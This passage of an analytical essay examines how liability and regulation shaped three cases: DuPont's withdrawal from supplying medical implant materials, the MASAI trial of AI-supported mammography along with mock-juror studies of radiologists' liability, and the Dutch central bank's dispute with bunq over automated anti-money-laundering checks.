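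Galasso and Luo write that DuPont won every suit that went to trial, but at least one of those wins seems to have come only on appeal. The Gray Sheet's *DuPont*, a trade-press report, records that an Oregon jury awarded a patient, Judy Hoyt, $468,000 because DuPont had failed to warn consumers. The Eighth Circuit later cited the Oregon appeals court's 1995 decision in Hoyt's case as favouring suppliers.

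The litigation took ten years and cost DuPont more than $40 million, according to Galasso and Luo. The House committee says only "several million dollars". Even the lower figure is thousands of times what DuPont earned from the implants.

### Why leaving was cheaper than taking more care

In January 1993 DuPont told its customers that it would phase out sales of materials for permanent implants within about a year. In its letter, which Galasso and Luo reprint, DuPont blamed the "unpredictable and excessive costs" of dealing with implant makers. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning had stopped such sales in 1992, during a separate wave of suits over silicone breast implants. In a survey for the device industry's trade association, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly for fear of lawsuits. Many of the others wanted the maker to promise to cover their legal costs and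 to prove it had the insurance to do so.

Galasso and Luo explain the decision with a simple model. A supplier sells one material to implant makers and to other industries, whose demand is θ times as large. If it charges implant makers a price p, they buy 1 − p units. Production costs nothing, but each unit that goes into an implant brings an expected legal cost of l. The supplier's profit from implants is therefore

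(p − l) × (1 − p).

The supplier's best price is (1 + l)/2, which leaves a profit of (1 − l)²/4. As l rises, the price rises and fewer implant projects are worth starting. Implant makers won't pay more than 1, so once l is greater than 1, the supplier loses money at any price they would accept. It then does best to stop selling for implants and keep the θ/4 profit it makes from other customers.

The supplier loses very little by leaving the implant market. According to the trade association's report, polymer sales for implants were 0.005% of sales to other industries, which would make θ about 20,000. The supplier could not realistically have raised its price instead, because $40 million spread over 26,000 implants is about $1,500 each, many times the $50 starting price of the whole device.

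More care would not have helped DuPont much either. It had already given warnings, and patients sued anyway. To do more, it would have needed experts to check the design of every implant containing its materials, which earned it only a few cents per device. Liability seems to have made some device manufacturers more careful, but a manufacturer can redesign its product, while DuPont could only supply the film or refuse to.

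### The fall in implant patents

The study covers 46,645 medical-device patents with application dates from 1985 to 1995. The US patent office sorts these into about 2,700 narrow technical groups. Galasso and Luo searched the patents' text for implant terms and classified a group as implants if at least 80% of its patents contained them. They compared these groups with all other device groups before and after Vitek's bankruptcy in 1990. They left out jaw and breast implants, whose makers had separate problems.

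After 1990 the other groups averaged 2.06 patents a year. Implant groups had previously averaged 0.52 fewer than the others, so they would have averaged 1.54 if that gap had continued. Their actual average was 0.56 lower than that, or 36%. As in Rogers's study, the fall is measured against the expected number, not the earlier level.

| Measure | Comparison | Change after 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| US implant patents | Other device patents | 36% below expected |
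| FDA applications for high-risk implants | Other high-risk devices | About 50% below expected |
| British implant patents of non-US applicants | Other device patents | No clear change |
| Patents on the polymers used in implants | Other chemical patents | No clear change |

The last two rows help identify the cause. Foreign implant makers could buy from suppliers outside the United States more easily, but they faced the same American courts when they sold there. If patients' fears or makers' own legal worries had caused the whole fall, foreign firms should have cut back as much as American ones, but they did not. The number of implant operations also did not fall relative to other procedures. Polymer research did not decline because its main customers were in other industries.

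Supply problems can explain the shortfall's growth better than its start. The shortfall appeared in 1990, but Dow and DuPont did not withdraw until 1992 and 1993. By 1995, it was about four times as large. Some of the early shortfall may reflect makers' expectation of shortages, or their fear of lawsuits like those against Vitek.

The shortage affected new implants more than existing ones, although the liability rules treated both alike. Companies stockpiled material for products they already sold and reassigned researchers to look for substitutes. Eleanor Gackstatter, president of the implant maker Meadox Medicals, asked Congress in 1994 how a firm could spare scarce material for research when surgeons needed its current products to save lives. Five members of the House committee who opposed the 1998 bill doubted there was any shortage, because a trade register still listed several makers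 for almost every implant supposedly at risk. But the register shows only that existing types of implant stayed on sale, as one would expect if firms were saving their materials for them.

### The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act

Congress passed the Act in August 1998. Suppliers were already winning in court, so the Act mainly let them win sooner. A company that supplies raw materials or components for an implant can now ask the court to dismiss the claims against it at the start of the case. The judge normally decides from written statements, and until then the patient has little right to demand the supplier's documents.

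The House committee describes several situations in which a patient can still sue:

- The supplier also made or sold the implant.
- The material did not meet the contract or agreed specifications, and this caused the injury.
- The supplier has the same owner as a maker or seller that cannot pay.
- A court has given final judgment in the patient's case against the maker, and the evidence shows that the supplier's negligence or deliberate wrongdoing helped cause the injury. The patient then has 90 days to ask the court to bring the supplier back, and must be unlikely to recover the full damages from anyone else.

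The Act does not apply to patients who blame the silicone in a gel breast implant, and an implant maker can still sue its supplier for breach of contract.

According to the Act's findings, now in *Title 21* of the U.S. Code, its protections "do not protect negligent suppliers". But the five dissenters argued that a supplier could escape liability even if it knew its material would cause injury, because a patient would have to try the case twice and prove negligence without having seen the supplier's files. The committee's majority did intend the last route to be narrow, for "extreme, unusual cases".

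Four or five years after the Act, American firms' implant patents had returned to their old level relative to other device patents. Galasso and Luo call this evidence only suggestive, because the difference between the years before and after the Act is statistically weak (p = 0.086) and makers had meanwhile found other materials and given suppliers stronger guarantees. They also conclude that the missing inventions were lost rather than just delayed, because patenting did not rise above its old relative level to make up for the earlier shortfall.

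### Patients whose implant maker is bankrupt

Vitek's remaining assets were mostly insurance policies, and its insurers agreed to pay out the remaining coverage. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported a settlement fund of $22 million with 2,300 claimants, an average of less than $10,000 each, or about 2% of what the Oregon jury awarded Hoyt. Patients also sued hundreds of the surgeons who had put the implants in. Many patients needed more treatment, since the surgeons' professional association recommended removing every implant.

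The House committee answered that a maker's bankruptcy does not make its supplier responsible. It could add that suing suppliers had done little for patients. DuPont spent $40 million on its defence, which would have nearly tripled the settlement fund.

But the Act took away patients' bargaining power over suppliers and their early access to documents that might have strengthened their case against the maker. Bringing a negligent supplier back into the case also requires a final judgment against the maker, and bankruptcy usually halts lawsuits against the bankrupt company. The patients who most need another defendant may therefore find it hardest to bring the supplier back.

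Congress could have both protected suppliers and compensated patients. When it limited vaccine makers' liability in 1986, it also set up a program that pays injured people without requiring them to prove fault. The 1998 Act has no such program. If the implant maker's insurance runs out and no surgeon was at fault, the patient bears the rest of the loss.

### Liability and control over the risk

The Eighth Circuit's ruling reflects a broader argument that whoever controls a risk should be liable for it. Vitek chose the film, designed the implant and decided how to test it, so the threat of damages could have led Vitek to make a safer product. If courts make a supplier pay for harm caused by designs it cannot change, the supplier is in effect insuring its customers, and it may reasonably refuse to do so for a few cents per implant.

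One objection is that a supplier does have some control, because it can refuse to sell. Because of the lawsuits, DuPont stopped supplying Vitek two months before the FDA's warning letter and more than a year before the recall. Galasso and Luo accept that supplier liability can be useful in principle when makers are likely to go bankrupt, since a higher price for the material can keep harmful products from being developed. But that works only if the supplier can tell dangerous customers from safe ones. DuPont could not readily do this and ended up refusing to sell to makers of permanent implants in general.

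A rule based on control alone would also be too generous to a supplier that hides what it knows. DuPont told Homsy about the studies of worn Teflon. If DuPont had kept them to itself, the case for protecting it would have been much weaker, even though Vitek would still have controlled the design.

Suits against the device makers themselves seem to do less lasting damage to innovation. Galasso and Luo (2026) studied lawsuits over medical devices more broadly in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*. According to their summary for the Cato Institute (2024), new product introductions in the affected categories fell during the litigation, which typically lasted about seven years, and then recovered. Patenting did not slow. This supports the view that the loss of suppliers made the 1990s case unusually harmful.

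Galasso and Luo expect similar problems in AI and robotics, where start-ups may depend on large companies for general-purpose components and go bankrupt if something goes wrong. The comparison is weaker where the supplier can monitor or update its product after selling it, as AI developers often can, because DuPont could do nothing about a film once it was in someone's jaw.

### Lost devices and harm to patients

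Galasso and Luo measured missing patents and applications but did not measure injuries. They estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year in lost benefits, or $11.9 billion on less cautious assumptions about how many hospitals would have used them. Both figures depend on what doctors, patients and hospitals gained from having one more device to choose from in 2009–2015, and they allow only partly for devices that fail. The calculation covers four types of device, including hip implants, so it would treat another hip implant like the ASR as a benefit.

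The shortfall extended to the most heavily cited patents, so some valuable implants were likely among those lost. Some patients probably did worse with older implants than they would have with the missing ones. But nobody has measured how many, and some of the missing implants might have failed as Vitek's did.

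## AI reading of mammograms and the radiologist's legal risk

In breast screening, unlike with implants, researchers have compared a new method with the old one in a large randomised trial. Swedish radiologists who used AI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists working without it. They needed little more than half as many readings and raised almost the same number of false alarms. A hospital thinking of adopting this method has to consider the legal risk when a radiologist misses a cancer that the software marked. Researchers have studied this risk by giving invented malpractice cases to people acting as jurors.

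### Double reading and the cancers it misses

In most European screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is called double reading. If they find something suspicious, the programme recalls the woman for more tests. A recall that turns up no cancer is a false positive. An interval cancer is one found after a normal result and before the next scheduled screening. These tumours tend to be aggressive. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes their frequency as a central measure of how well a screening test works.

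Double reading misses many cancers. Germany's programme detected about 70% to 72% of them between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Some of the undetected cancers were not visible at the time. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists look again at the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists classed 37 of the cancers (31%) as potentially missed and saw nothing abnormal in the other 82 cases.

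The practice also takes a lot of specialist time. Radiologists read hundreds of images a week, most of them normal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, notes that programmes are short of radiologists just as new guidelines extend screening to more age groups.

### The MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers led by Kristina Lång of Lund University randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading, and later excluded 19 of them. In the AI group, the software, Transpara, gave each mammogram a risk score and marked any suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the low-risk and intermediate-risk mammograms, and two read the high-risk ones.

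An early safety check covered the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues published the full detection results in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (2025). Gommers, Hernström and colleagues added two years of follow-up in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026).

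| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| of which invasive | 270 | 217 |
| of which in situ (not yet invasive) | 68 | 45 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives (recalls minus cancers) | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers per 1,000 women and did 44% fewer readings. The false-positive rate was about 1.5% in both groups.

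The trial's main aim was to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse than double reading, which meant ruling out an increase of more than 20% in the interval cancer rate. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial passed narrowly. A difference of 12% could easily be chance (p = 0.41), but the Lancet's press release, published by ecancer as *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), presents it as an established reduction. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer of the aggressive subtypes (43 against 59), but the researchers offered those figures only as description.

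The clearer gain was in sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening caught. It was 80.5% with AI (338 of 420 cancers) and 73.8% without (262 of 355; p = 0.031). But sensitivity also rises with overdiagnosis, when radiologists find cancers that would never have caused symptoms and women go through treatment they didn't need.

The table gives some reason to worry about overdiagnosis. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared over the next two years. Chance may explain part of the gap. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found later, for instance at the next screening, and finding those early may help. The rest may have been overdiagnosed. But 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive, and 12 of the 23 extra in situ cancers were of the highest grade, with no increase in the lowest. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*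 treats the small invasive tumours as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That seems more likely, but the next screening round is a better test. If the AI group's extra cancers were just found early, its radiologists should find fewer next time.

MASAI also does not show that AI-supported screening prevents deaths. Screening saves lives mainly by catching cancers early, so a benefit is plausible, but two years is too short to measure it.

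The trial also provides no direct evidence on AI reading alone, because a radiologist looked at every scan. Mammograms averaged 1.15 readings each in the AI group and 2.07 in the other group. AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* reports that in another Swedish study, led by Karin Dembrower of the Karolinska Institute, AI alone and AI with one radiologist each performed about as well as two radiologists. But two radiologists also read the scans in that study, so the women were not relying on software alone.

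### How custom protects the old method

American courts traditionally judge doctors by customary practice, which expert witnesses describe to the court. A physician must "exercise the skill and knowledge normally possessed" by other physicians (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*). Some jurisdictions now ask what a reasonable physician would have done, which leaves more room for a better but unusual method.

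Where two radiologists normally read each mammogram, a rule that judges care by customary practice protects a hospital that keeps using two, even if AI would have caught a cancer they missed. A judge can dismiss a claim before it reaches a jury if the doctor plainly followed accepted practice. But if the hospital replaces one of the radiologists with software, a patient's lawyer can ask why a second radiologist didn't read the scan.

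Custom can also protect a newer method once enough doctors use it. Courts may accept the practice of a "respectable minority" of the profession, so early adopters may be protected before most of their colleagues switch. The same rule lets doctors who keep using the old method defend it after it has become the minority practice.

In AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, legal scholars argue that doctors are legally safest using AI as a "confirmatory tool", following its advice when it matches standard care and ignoring it otherwise. Using AI this way loses most of its benefit, since its advice can improve on a doctor's decision only when the two differ.

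### Doctors who accept or reject AI advice

In March 2020, Tobia and colleagues tested whether potential jurors would punish a doctor for taking unusual advice. They recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults, who read about a woman with ovarian cancer. A hospital AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times as much, and her doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed her in every version. Participants rated whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision on a scale from 1 to 7, with higher scores suggesting a lower risk of liability. The researchers excluded about a third of the participants, nearly all for failing comprehension checks, but the results held with them included.

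Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The doctors stood in for the independent medical experts whom German courts usually appoint and whose opinions often decide cases.

| AI's advice | Doctor's decision | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
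|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepts | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Non-standard | Accepts | Non-standard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Rejects | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Standard | Rejects | Non-standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |

In the 2020 sample, the AI's advice affected doctors' scores more than custom did. Doctors who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 when the AI had recommended it but 4.55 when it had recommended the unusual, higher dose, a difference of 1.22 points for the same treatment and the same harm. Among doctors who followed the AI's advice, those who gave the standard dose scored only 0.68 points higher than those who gave the unusual one.

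Both effects shrank in the later American sample, to 0.42 and 0.29 points. In all three later groups, accepting non-standard advice scored about the same as rejecting it. Ordinary people and doctors therefore seem less attached to custom than the legal scholars feared, though a judge who applies the older rule could still end a case before their views mattered. The German doctors were volunteers from four university hospitals and may be more comfortable with AI than most doctors.

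### Radiologists who miss what the AI found

These experiments did not include a doctor working without AI, so they could not show whether a hospital increases its legal risk by introducing it. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues included a version without AI in a study that *NEJM AI* published in 2025. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 people read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and 682 about one who had missed a cancer. Each person read one of five versions and judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table gives the share who sided with the patient.

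| What the mock jurors read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but half of its alerts are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain-bleed case, a radiologist who overrode a correct alert was judged much more harshly than one who had no AI. When the AI also missed the bleed, the radiologist was judged about the same as one without it. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein attributes this to people's tendency to assume AI gets everything right. Telling them the AI's error rate made them more sympathetic to the radiologist, although the effect was smaller in the cancer case.

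A radiologist sued over a mammogram could use the same defence, because false alarms are common in screening. Even in MASAI's AI group, about 70% of the women recalled did not have cancer.

A radiologist's legal risk also depends on how they use the software. In a second experiment by the same team, 282 mock jurors considered a case in which AI flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist missed. Nearly 75% found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the alert, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The lower figure is roughly the same as the risk without AI, but reading every scan twice would use up much of the time that AI saved in Sweden.

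These experiments all used short written cases. Real jurors hear opposing experts and argue with one another, and most claims settle before they reach a jury. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether the extra reading would help a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality. None of the experiments included a hospital that had replaced its second reader with software, the change that matters most for screening.

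### Four combinations of doctor and AI

For a radiologist reading mammograms, the legal incentives look like this:

- The AI is right and the radiologist follows it. The patient gets the correct result and has no reason to sue.
- The AI is right and the radiologist overrides it. If the AI had flagged a cancer, this is the worst position to be in, with 73% to 79% of mock jurors on the patient's side. If it had correctly cleared the scan, the woman has an unnecessary recall.
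- The AI is wrong and the radiologist follows it. When both miss a cancer, the radiologist is about as exposed as someone working without AI. A false alert leads to an unnecessary recall, which is unlikely to end in court.
- The AI is wrong and the radiologist overrides it. The patient is better off but may never know it, so the radiologist gets no legal credit.

A radiologist who thinks only about lawsuits should therefore recall almost every woman the AI flags. Baird makes this point in the Penn State article and adds that these recalls cause patients anxiety and lead to extra tests. The law gave Jane, the doctor in Parchomovsky and Stein's example, a reason to avoid a better method, but it may push radiologists to follow the new tool even when they have good grounds to disagree with it.

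A rough calculation from the cancer case suggests that legal risk need not stop a hospital from buying the software. Without AI, 65.2% of mock jurors sided with the patient. With AI, the figure was 63.5% if the software had also missed the cancer and 78.7% if it had found it. If radiologists miss as many cancers as before, AI increases their legal risk only if the software flagged more than about 11% of the cancers they missed. If they miss 12% fewer, which was MASAI's uncertain estimate for interval cancers, that threshold rises to about 70%.

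The calculation assumes that patients are equally likely to sue with and without AI, which may be too optimistic. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently on the images. A stored alert is useful evidence for a patient's lawyer.

### Automation bias and other reasons for caution

Doctors can also defer to software without thinking about lawsuits. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output and check it less carefully. Adnan Taib of the University of Nottingham and colleagues studied it by tracking where radiologists looked as they read 60 mammograms. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that in the 14 cases where the AI had wrongly given the all-clear, radiologists using it caught 39% of the cancers, while those working alone caught 71%. Those with AI also searched the images slightly less, but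 they correctly dismissed more false alerts than unaided radiologists did.

The legal incentives do little to correct this. A radiologist who misses a cancer that the AI also missed faces no extra penalty, and may do better in court if the software is known to be reliable. Yet the radiologists in Taib's study did worst on the scans where the AI missed the cancer.

That is a warning about individual cases, not evidence that AI makes screening worse overall. The researchers deliberately included far more AI errors than occur in practice, and the radiologists had little experience with the software. Any automation bias in MASAI is already reflected in its results, and its radiologists still found more cancers. The danger is greater if the software gets worse after radiologists have learned to trust it. Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna, who wrote an editorial on the study, pointed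 out that an update to the software or the mammography machine could cause this. Clauser recommended that each hospital regularly test its system on scans representative of its own patients.

MASAI's results may not hold elsewhere either. The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. The researchers did not record race or ethnicity, so they could not check whether the software worked equally well for different groups.

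### How far AI-supported screening has spread

By early 2026, many Swedish regions had started using AI in screening. Lång told Lund University that this took little more than connecting the software to existing computer systems. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports that programmes in Sweden and Denmark adopted AI largely because they were short of staff.

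Other countries are moving more slowly. Ireland's health service was still "exploring" the technology in October 2026, according to The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State's breast cancer screening* (2026). In November, England launched a £10 million trial called EDITH, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The trial will test whether software can replace the second human reader, as Yesil (2026) explains in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*.

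Many radiologists fear lawsuits, but there is little sign that this explains these differences. *Radiologist burnout* reports that more than half of the breast-imaging specialists in one survey named fear of lawsuits as a source of stress. In a survey of European radiologists, 41% expected to bear the legal responsibility for an AI system's errors, and 41% wanted to divide it with the manufacturer. Neither survey shows whether any programme turned AI down because of such worries. Most of the evidence on jurors is American, while the programmes that have adopted or are testing AI are mainly European.

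Product approval does not explain the pace either, at least for Transpara, which both American and European regulators allow on the market. Rules about how screening works may matter more. Germany's programme requires two independent radiologists to read each mammogram. A programme with that rule can give both radiologists AI as an aid but can't save labour by dropping one. If the rule stays in place after good evidence shows that one radiologist with AI does better than two, it will clearly be entrenchment.

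Lång has said that researchers still need to study cost-effectiveness. Without those figures, a health service cannot easily tell whether the savings from fewer readings will cover the cost of the software and the extra treatment.

Lack of evidence is the most convincing reason for the slower countries' caution, though it is weaker than it was. MASAI's follow-up results came out only in January 2026, after Swedish regions had begun using AI. England's trial will include more women, at 30 sites, and test a bigger change, since MASAI kept two readers for the high-risk scans. If MASAI's detection rates held elsewhere, each year of ordinary double reading while countries wait for that trial would miss about 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened that reading with AI would have found. Doctors would find these cancers later, though some might never need to be found.

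## The Dutch central bank's dispute with bunq over automated customer checks

In a dispute over money laundering checks, the Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), wanted the online bank bunq to ask every new customer what the account was for, while bunq preferred to infer this from data. Like Germany's requirement that two radiologists read each mammogram, DNB's demand was about method. In October 2022 a Dutch court sided with bunq on that point, and news outlets reported that banks could use AI to check for money laundering. The ruling was narrower than those reports suggested, and DNB later fined bunq over how it had monitored some of its riskiest customers.

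### Asking customers or inferring from data

The Dutch anti-money-laundering act, the Wwft, requires a bank to identify each customer and, if the customer is a company, the person who ultimately owns or controls it (the beneficial owner). The bank must also establish the purpose and intended nature of the relationship before it starts. It must then check the customer's transactions against what it knows about the customer, look into the source of the money where necessary, and report unusual transactions to the national Financial Intelligence Unit. Stricter checks apply to politically exposed persons, such as senior politicians.

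Banks usually do the first part with interviews and questionnaires, according to *Ruling on use of AI in banking security*, a news report by the law firm Pinsent Masons. Bunq instead gave new personal customers a "regular user profile", which it had built by analysing its customer data with AI. Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence* gives examples of the profile's limits: an age between 18 and 60, up to 150 payments a month and a balance of no more than €10,000. Most customers stayed within the profile, and bunq assumed they posed a low risk. It kept checking whether each customer still fitted the profile, and asked questions when one did not.

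DNB objected that bunq was only guessing at the purpose of the account, and would learn the real one after the customer had started moving money. It also argued that bunq could not recognise unusual behaviour if it expected the same behaviour from everyone. Bunq's founder, Ali Niknam, replied in a letter to customers that questionnaires amount to asking people "Are you a fraudster?" (bunq (2022) published the letter on the day of the ruling.)

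Both sides had a point. A customer who receives €5,000 three times a week and forwards it each time moves €780,000 a year, with about 26 payments a month and a balance that never needs to exceed €10,000. That customer looks regular on the three published limits alone. A questionnaire would give the bank a statement to compare with the payments, even though a criminal could lie on it. If the customer had written "salary and rent", the mismatch would be obvious to anyone who made the comparison.

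### From the 2019 instruction to the tribunal

DNB inspected bunq in November 2018 and found breaches of several rules. On 18 July 2019 it issued an instruction, a formal order to end them. Bunq objected, and DNB rejected the objection in February 2020. A year later the Rotterdam court struck out only the part of the instruction about validating bunq's changes. Both sides appealed to the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for disputes of this kind. Allen & Overy note that Dutch banks seldom take their supervisor to court.

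The tribunal ruled on 18 October 2022. The table is based on DNB's accounts of the ruling and a summary by another law firm, Bird & Bird, titled *New technologies in customer due diligence and transaction monitoring allowed*.

| Subject | DNB's complaint or demand | Tribunal's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of personal accounts | Bunq assumed the purpose without asking | Breach not proved |
| Purpose of business accounts | Bunq updated old files from information it already held | Breach not proved |
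| Transaction monitoring | A shared profile could not reveal unusual behaviour | Breach not proved |
| General rules on managing integrity risks | Bunq did not comply | Breach not proved |
| Beneficial owners | Bunq did not do enough to establish who they were | Breach upheld |
| Source of funds | Bunq did not investigate enough | Breach upheld |
| Politically exposed persons | Bunq did not apply the stricter checks properly | Breach upheld |
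| Checks on bunq's repairs | Bunq must get an outside validation and a management statement | Not necessary to end the breaches |

The tribunal reasoned that the act requires a bank to know enough about the purpose of a customer relationship to assess the risk the customer poses, but does not specify how the bank must find out. An assumption can be enough if the bank has good reasons for it. DNB's case on monitoring also failed, because it depended largely on DNB's objection to the shared profile.

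The three complaints that DNB won concern facts about a particular person or company. A group profile may show that most people aged 30 use their accounts for wages and groceries, but it cannot show who controls a certain company or where one customer got €200,000. The tribunal also accepted that a supervisor can fault a bank for poor judgement, even under an open rule, if it gives reasons. DNB cites this part of the ruling for the example that a bank should ask more questions when a customer's payslip cannot explain the size of their transactions.

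### What the court did not decide about AI

DNB's main complaint was that bunq had not established the purpose of its accounts, a complaint that would have applied equally to a bank that guessed the purpose without a computer. But DutchNews.nl's *Bunq can use AI to check for money laundering, court rules* (2022) reported that DNB had been wrong to ban bunq from screening customers with AI, and bunq (2022) announced that it had won a landmark case over the use of modern technology.

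DutchNews.nl reports the ruling more accurately later in its article, where it says that DNB had not sufficiently proved that bunq's method broke the law. Bird & Bird goes a little further and reads the ruling as a finding that the method complied. Either way, the tribunal was deciding what the act allows. It did not assess whether data analysis catches more money laundering than questionnaires do, so the ruling is not evidence that bunq's method was safer.

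In its *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022), DNB emphasised the three breaches it had proved, but also promised to consider what the ruling meant for its supervision and for the use of technology. Its policy was already changing. Its September 2022 study, *Van herstel naar balans* ("From repair to balance"), had recommended matching checks more closely to risk. Bunq pointed out that the study also favoured machine learning. The finance minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that it was mainly for DNB to decide how the ruling should affect its supervision.

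Members of parliament also asked whether prosecutors would accept the new approach of "no fear of getting it wrong". This mattered because banks have to worry about prosecutors as well as their supervisor. ING paid €775 million in 2018 to settle a money-laundering case, and ABN Amro paid €480 million in 2021. A bank worried about a similar settlement may keep its questionnaires even after its supervisor stops insisting on them, just as a doctor may follow customary practice for protection in court.

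### The 2025 fine

On 6 May 2025 DNB fined bunq €2.6 million, about 5% of its 2023 profit, for poor monitoring of high-risk customers between January 2021 and May 2022. Bunq had been repairing its procedures since the 2019 instruction. In December 2021 DNB gave it a last chance to finish and announced a new inspection for the following spring. In that inspection DNB examined 36 customer files and judged the monitoring inadequate in 24.

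DNB's *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete aan bunq B.V* (2025), the decision imposing the fine, describes four of these customers in detail. One was a flower trader. Bunq had recorded expected transactions of €20,000 to €40,000 a month, but a few months later the trader was expecting about €1.5 million a month. When bunq asked for an explanation, the trader sent a letter and supporting documents. The letter mentioned suppliers in Kenya, Ecuador, Colombia and Israel, but the account showed no payments to those countries, and a large share of the outgoing money went to the Czech Republic and Lithuania. A bunq analyst nevertheless praised the trader's "full transparency" and cleared the account.

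DNB only had to show that bunq had not investigated the trader thoroughly enough, not that the trader was laundering money. The case is awkward for both sides of the earlier dispute. Bunq did question the trader, but the answers were a poor guide to what the trader was doing, as Niknam had warned. The payment data contradicted those answers, and bunq did not follow up on the discrepancy.

In another file, the software itself seems to have failed. It raised no alert about a young customer whose transaction pattern DNB considered striking. For two other customers, it flagged some payments but missed similar or larger ones. Most of DNB's criticism, though, concerns how analysts handled alerts. They often dismissed them without giving a reason, or looked at one payment without considering the customer's overall behaviour.

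DNB did not object to bunq's combination of fixed rules and machine learning. In its *Beslissing op bezwaar* (2025), which rejected bunq's objection to the fine on 14 October 2025, DNB accepted that the design of the system was primarily a matter for bunq. It said it had looked at the result, meaning whether each file as a whole showed the monitoring that the act requires. This is a clear change from its 2019 position.

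Bunq raised several objections:

- It said that no monitoring system catches everything, and that missing fewer suspicious payments means flagging more innocent ones. DNB agreed, but replied that analysts could have caught many of the missed payments by considering the whole customer.
- It said that analysts had reviewed all the alerts, some of them in batches, and that a missing note does not prove a missing review. DNB answered that bunq first mentioned the batches in 2025, after repeated requests for complete files, and that the new records could not be matched to the old ones.
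- It said that DNB had promised by telephone in September 2023 not to punish anything that happened before that date. DNB denied this.
- It complained that DNB had chosen unusual files, partly with an "outlier-detection" model that could be biased and hard to explain. DNB replied that its inspectors made the final choice and that it used the model at other banks too.

In the last exchange, the two sides switched roles, and bunq, which had fought to use machine learning, warned the Dutch central bank about the risks of a black box.

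Bunq's argument about timing was stronger. By its own count, 8 of the 10 newer files, for customers it accepted after April 2022, met the standard. If that is right, 22 of the 26 older files failed. Bunq's repairs may have worked, but it chose four of the newer files itself, and new customers have had less time to do anything suspicious.

It is harder to decide whether bunq's errors were honest. DNB had warned it repeatedly, and the tribunal had upheld the complaint about sources of funds. But the tribunal removed the broader complaint about monitoring in the same ruling, which came after the period covered by the fine. Bunq could reasonably say that it did not yet know exactly what the law required of its monitoring. That excuse is weaker for closing alerts without a reason, which would be poor practice under any method.

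### Rules about method and rules about results

A rule about method prescribes the steps, such as asking every customer about the purpose of the account. It is easy to follow and enforce, since an inspector can see whether the form is there, but a bank complies even if the question is useless. The rule also makes the old method compulsory, so a bank with a better one must use both or persuade the supervisor to change the rule.

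A rule about results lets the bank choose its method. The supervisor must then say what result it expects and prove that the bank fell short, which DNB failed to do in 2022. DNB accepts that it must prove a breach beyond reasonable doubt to impose a fine. The bank has less certainty under such a rule, because it may learn only years later that its work was not good enough.

In money laundering, the "result" is also hard to observe. Successful laundering may never come to light, whereas a missed cancer is usually found eventually. In 2025 DNB assessed whether bunq's files showed thorough enough work, which is still partly a judgement about method. A supervisor could therefore bring back its preferred procedure by treating every departure from it as a poor result. Bunq accused DNB of something close to this, though asking a bank to read alerts properly and record why it closed them seems a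 modest demand.

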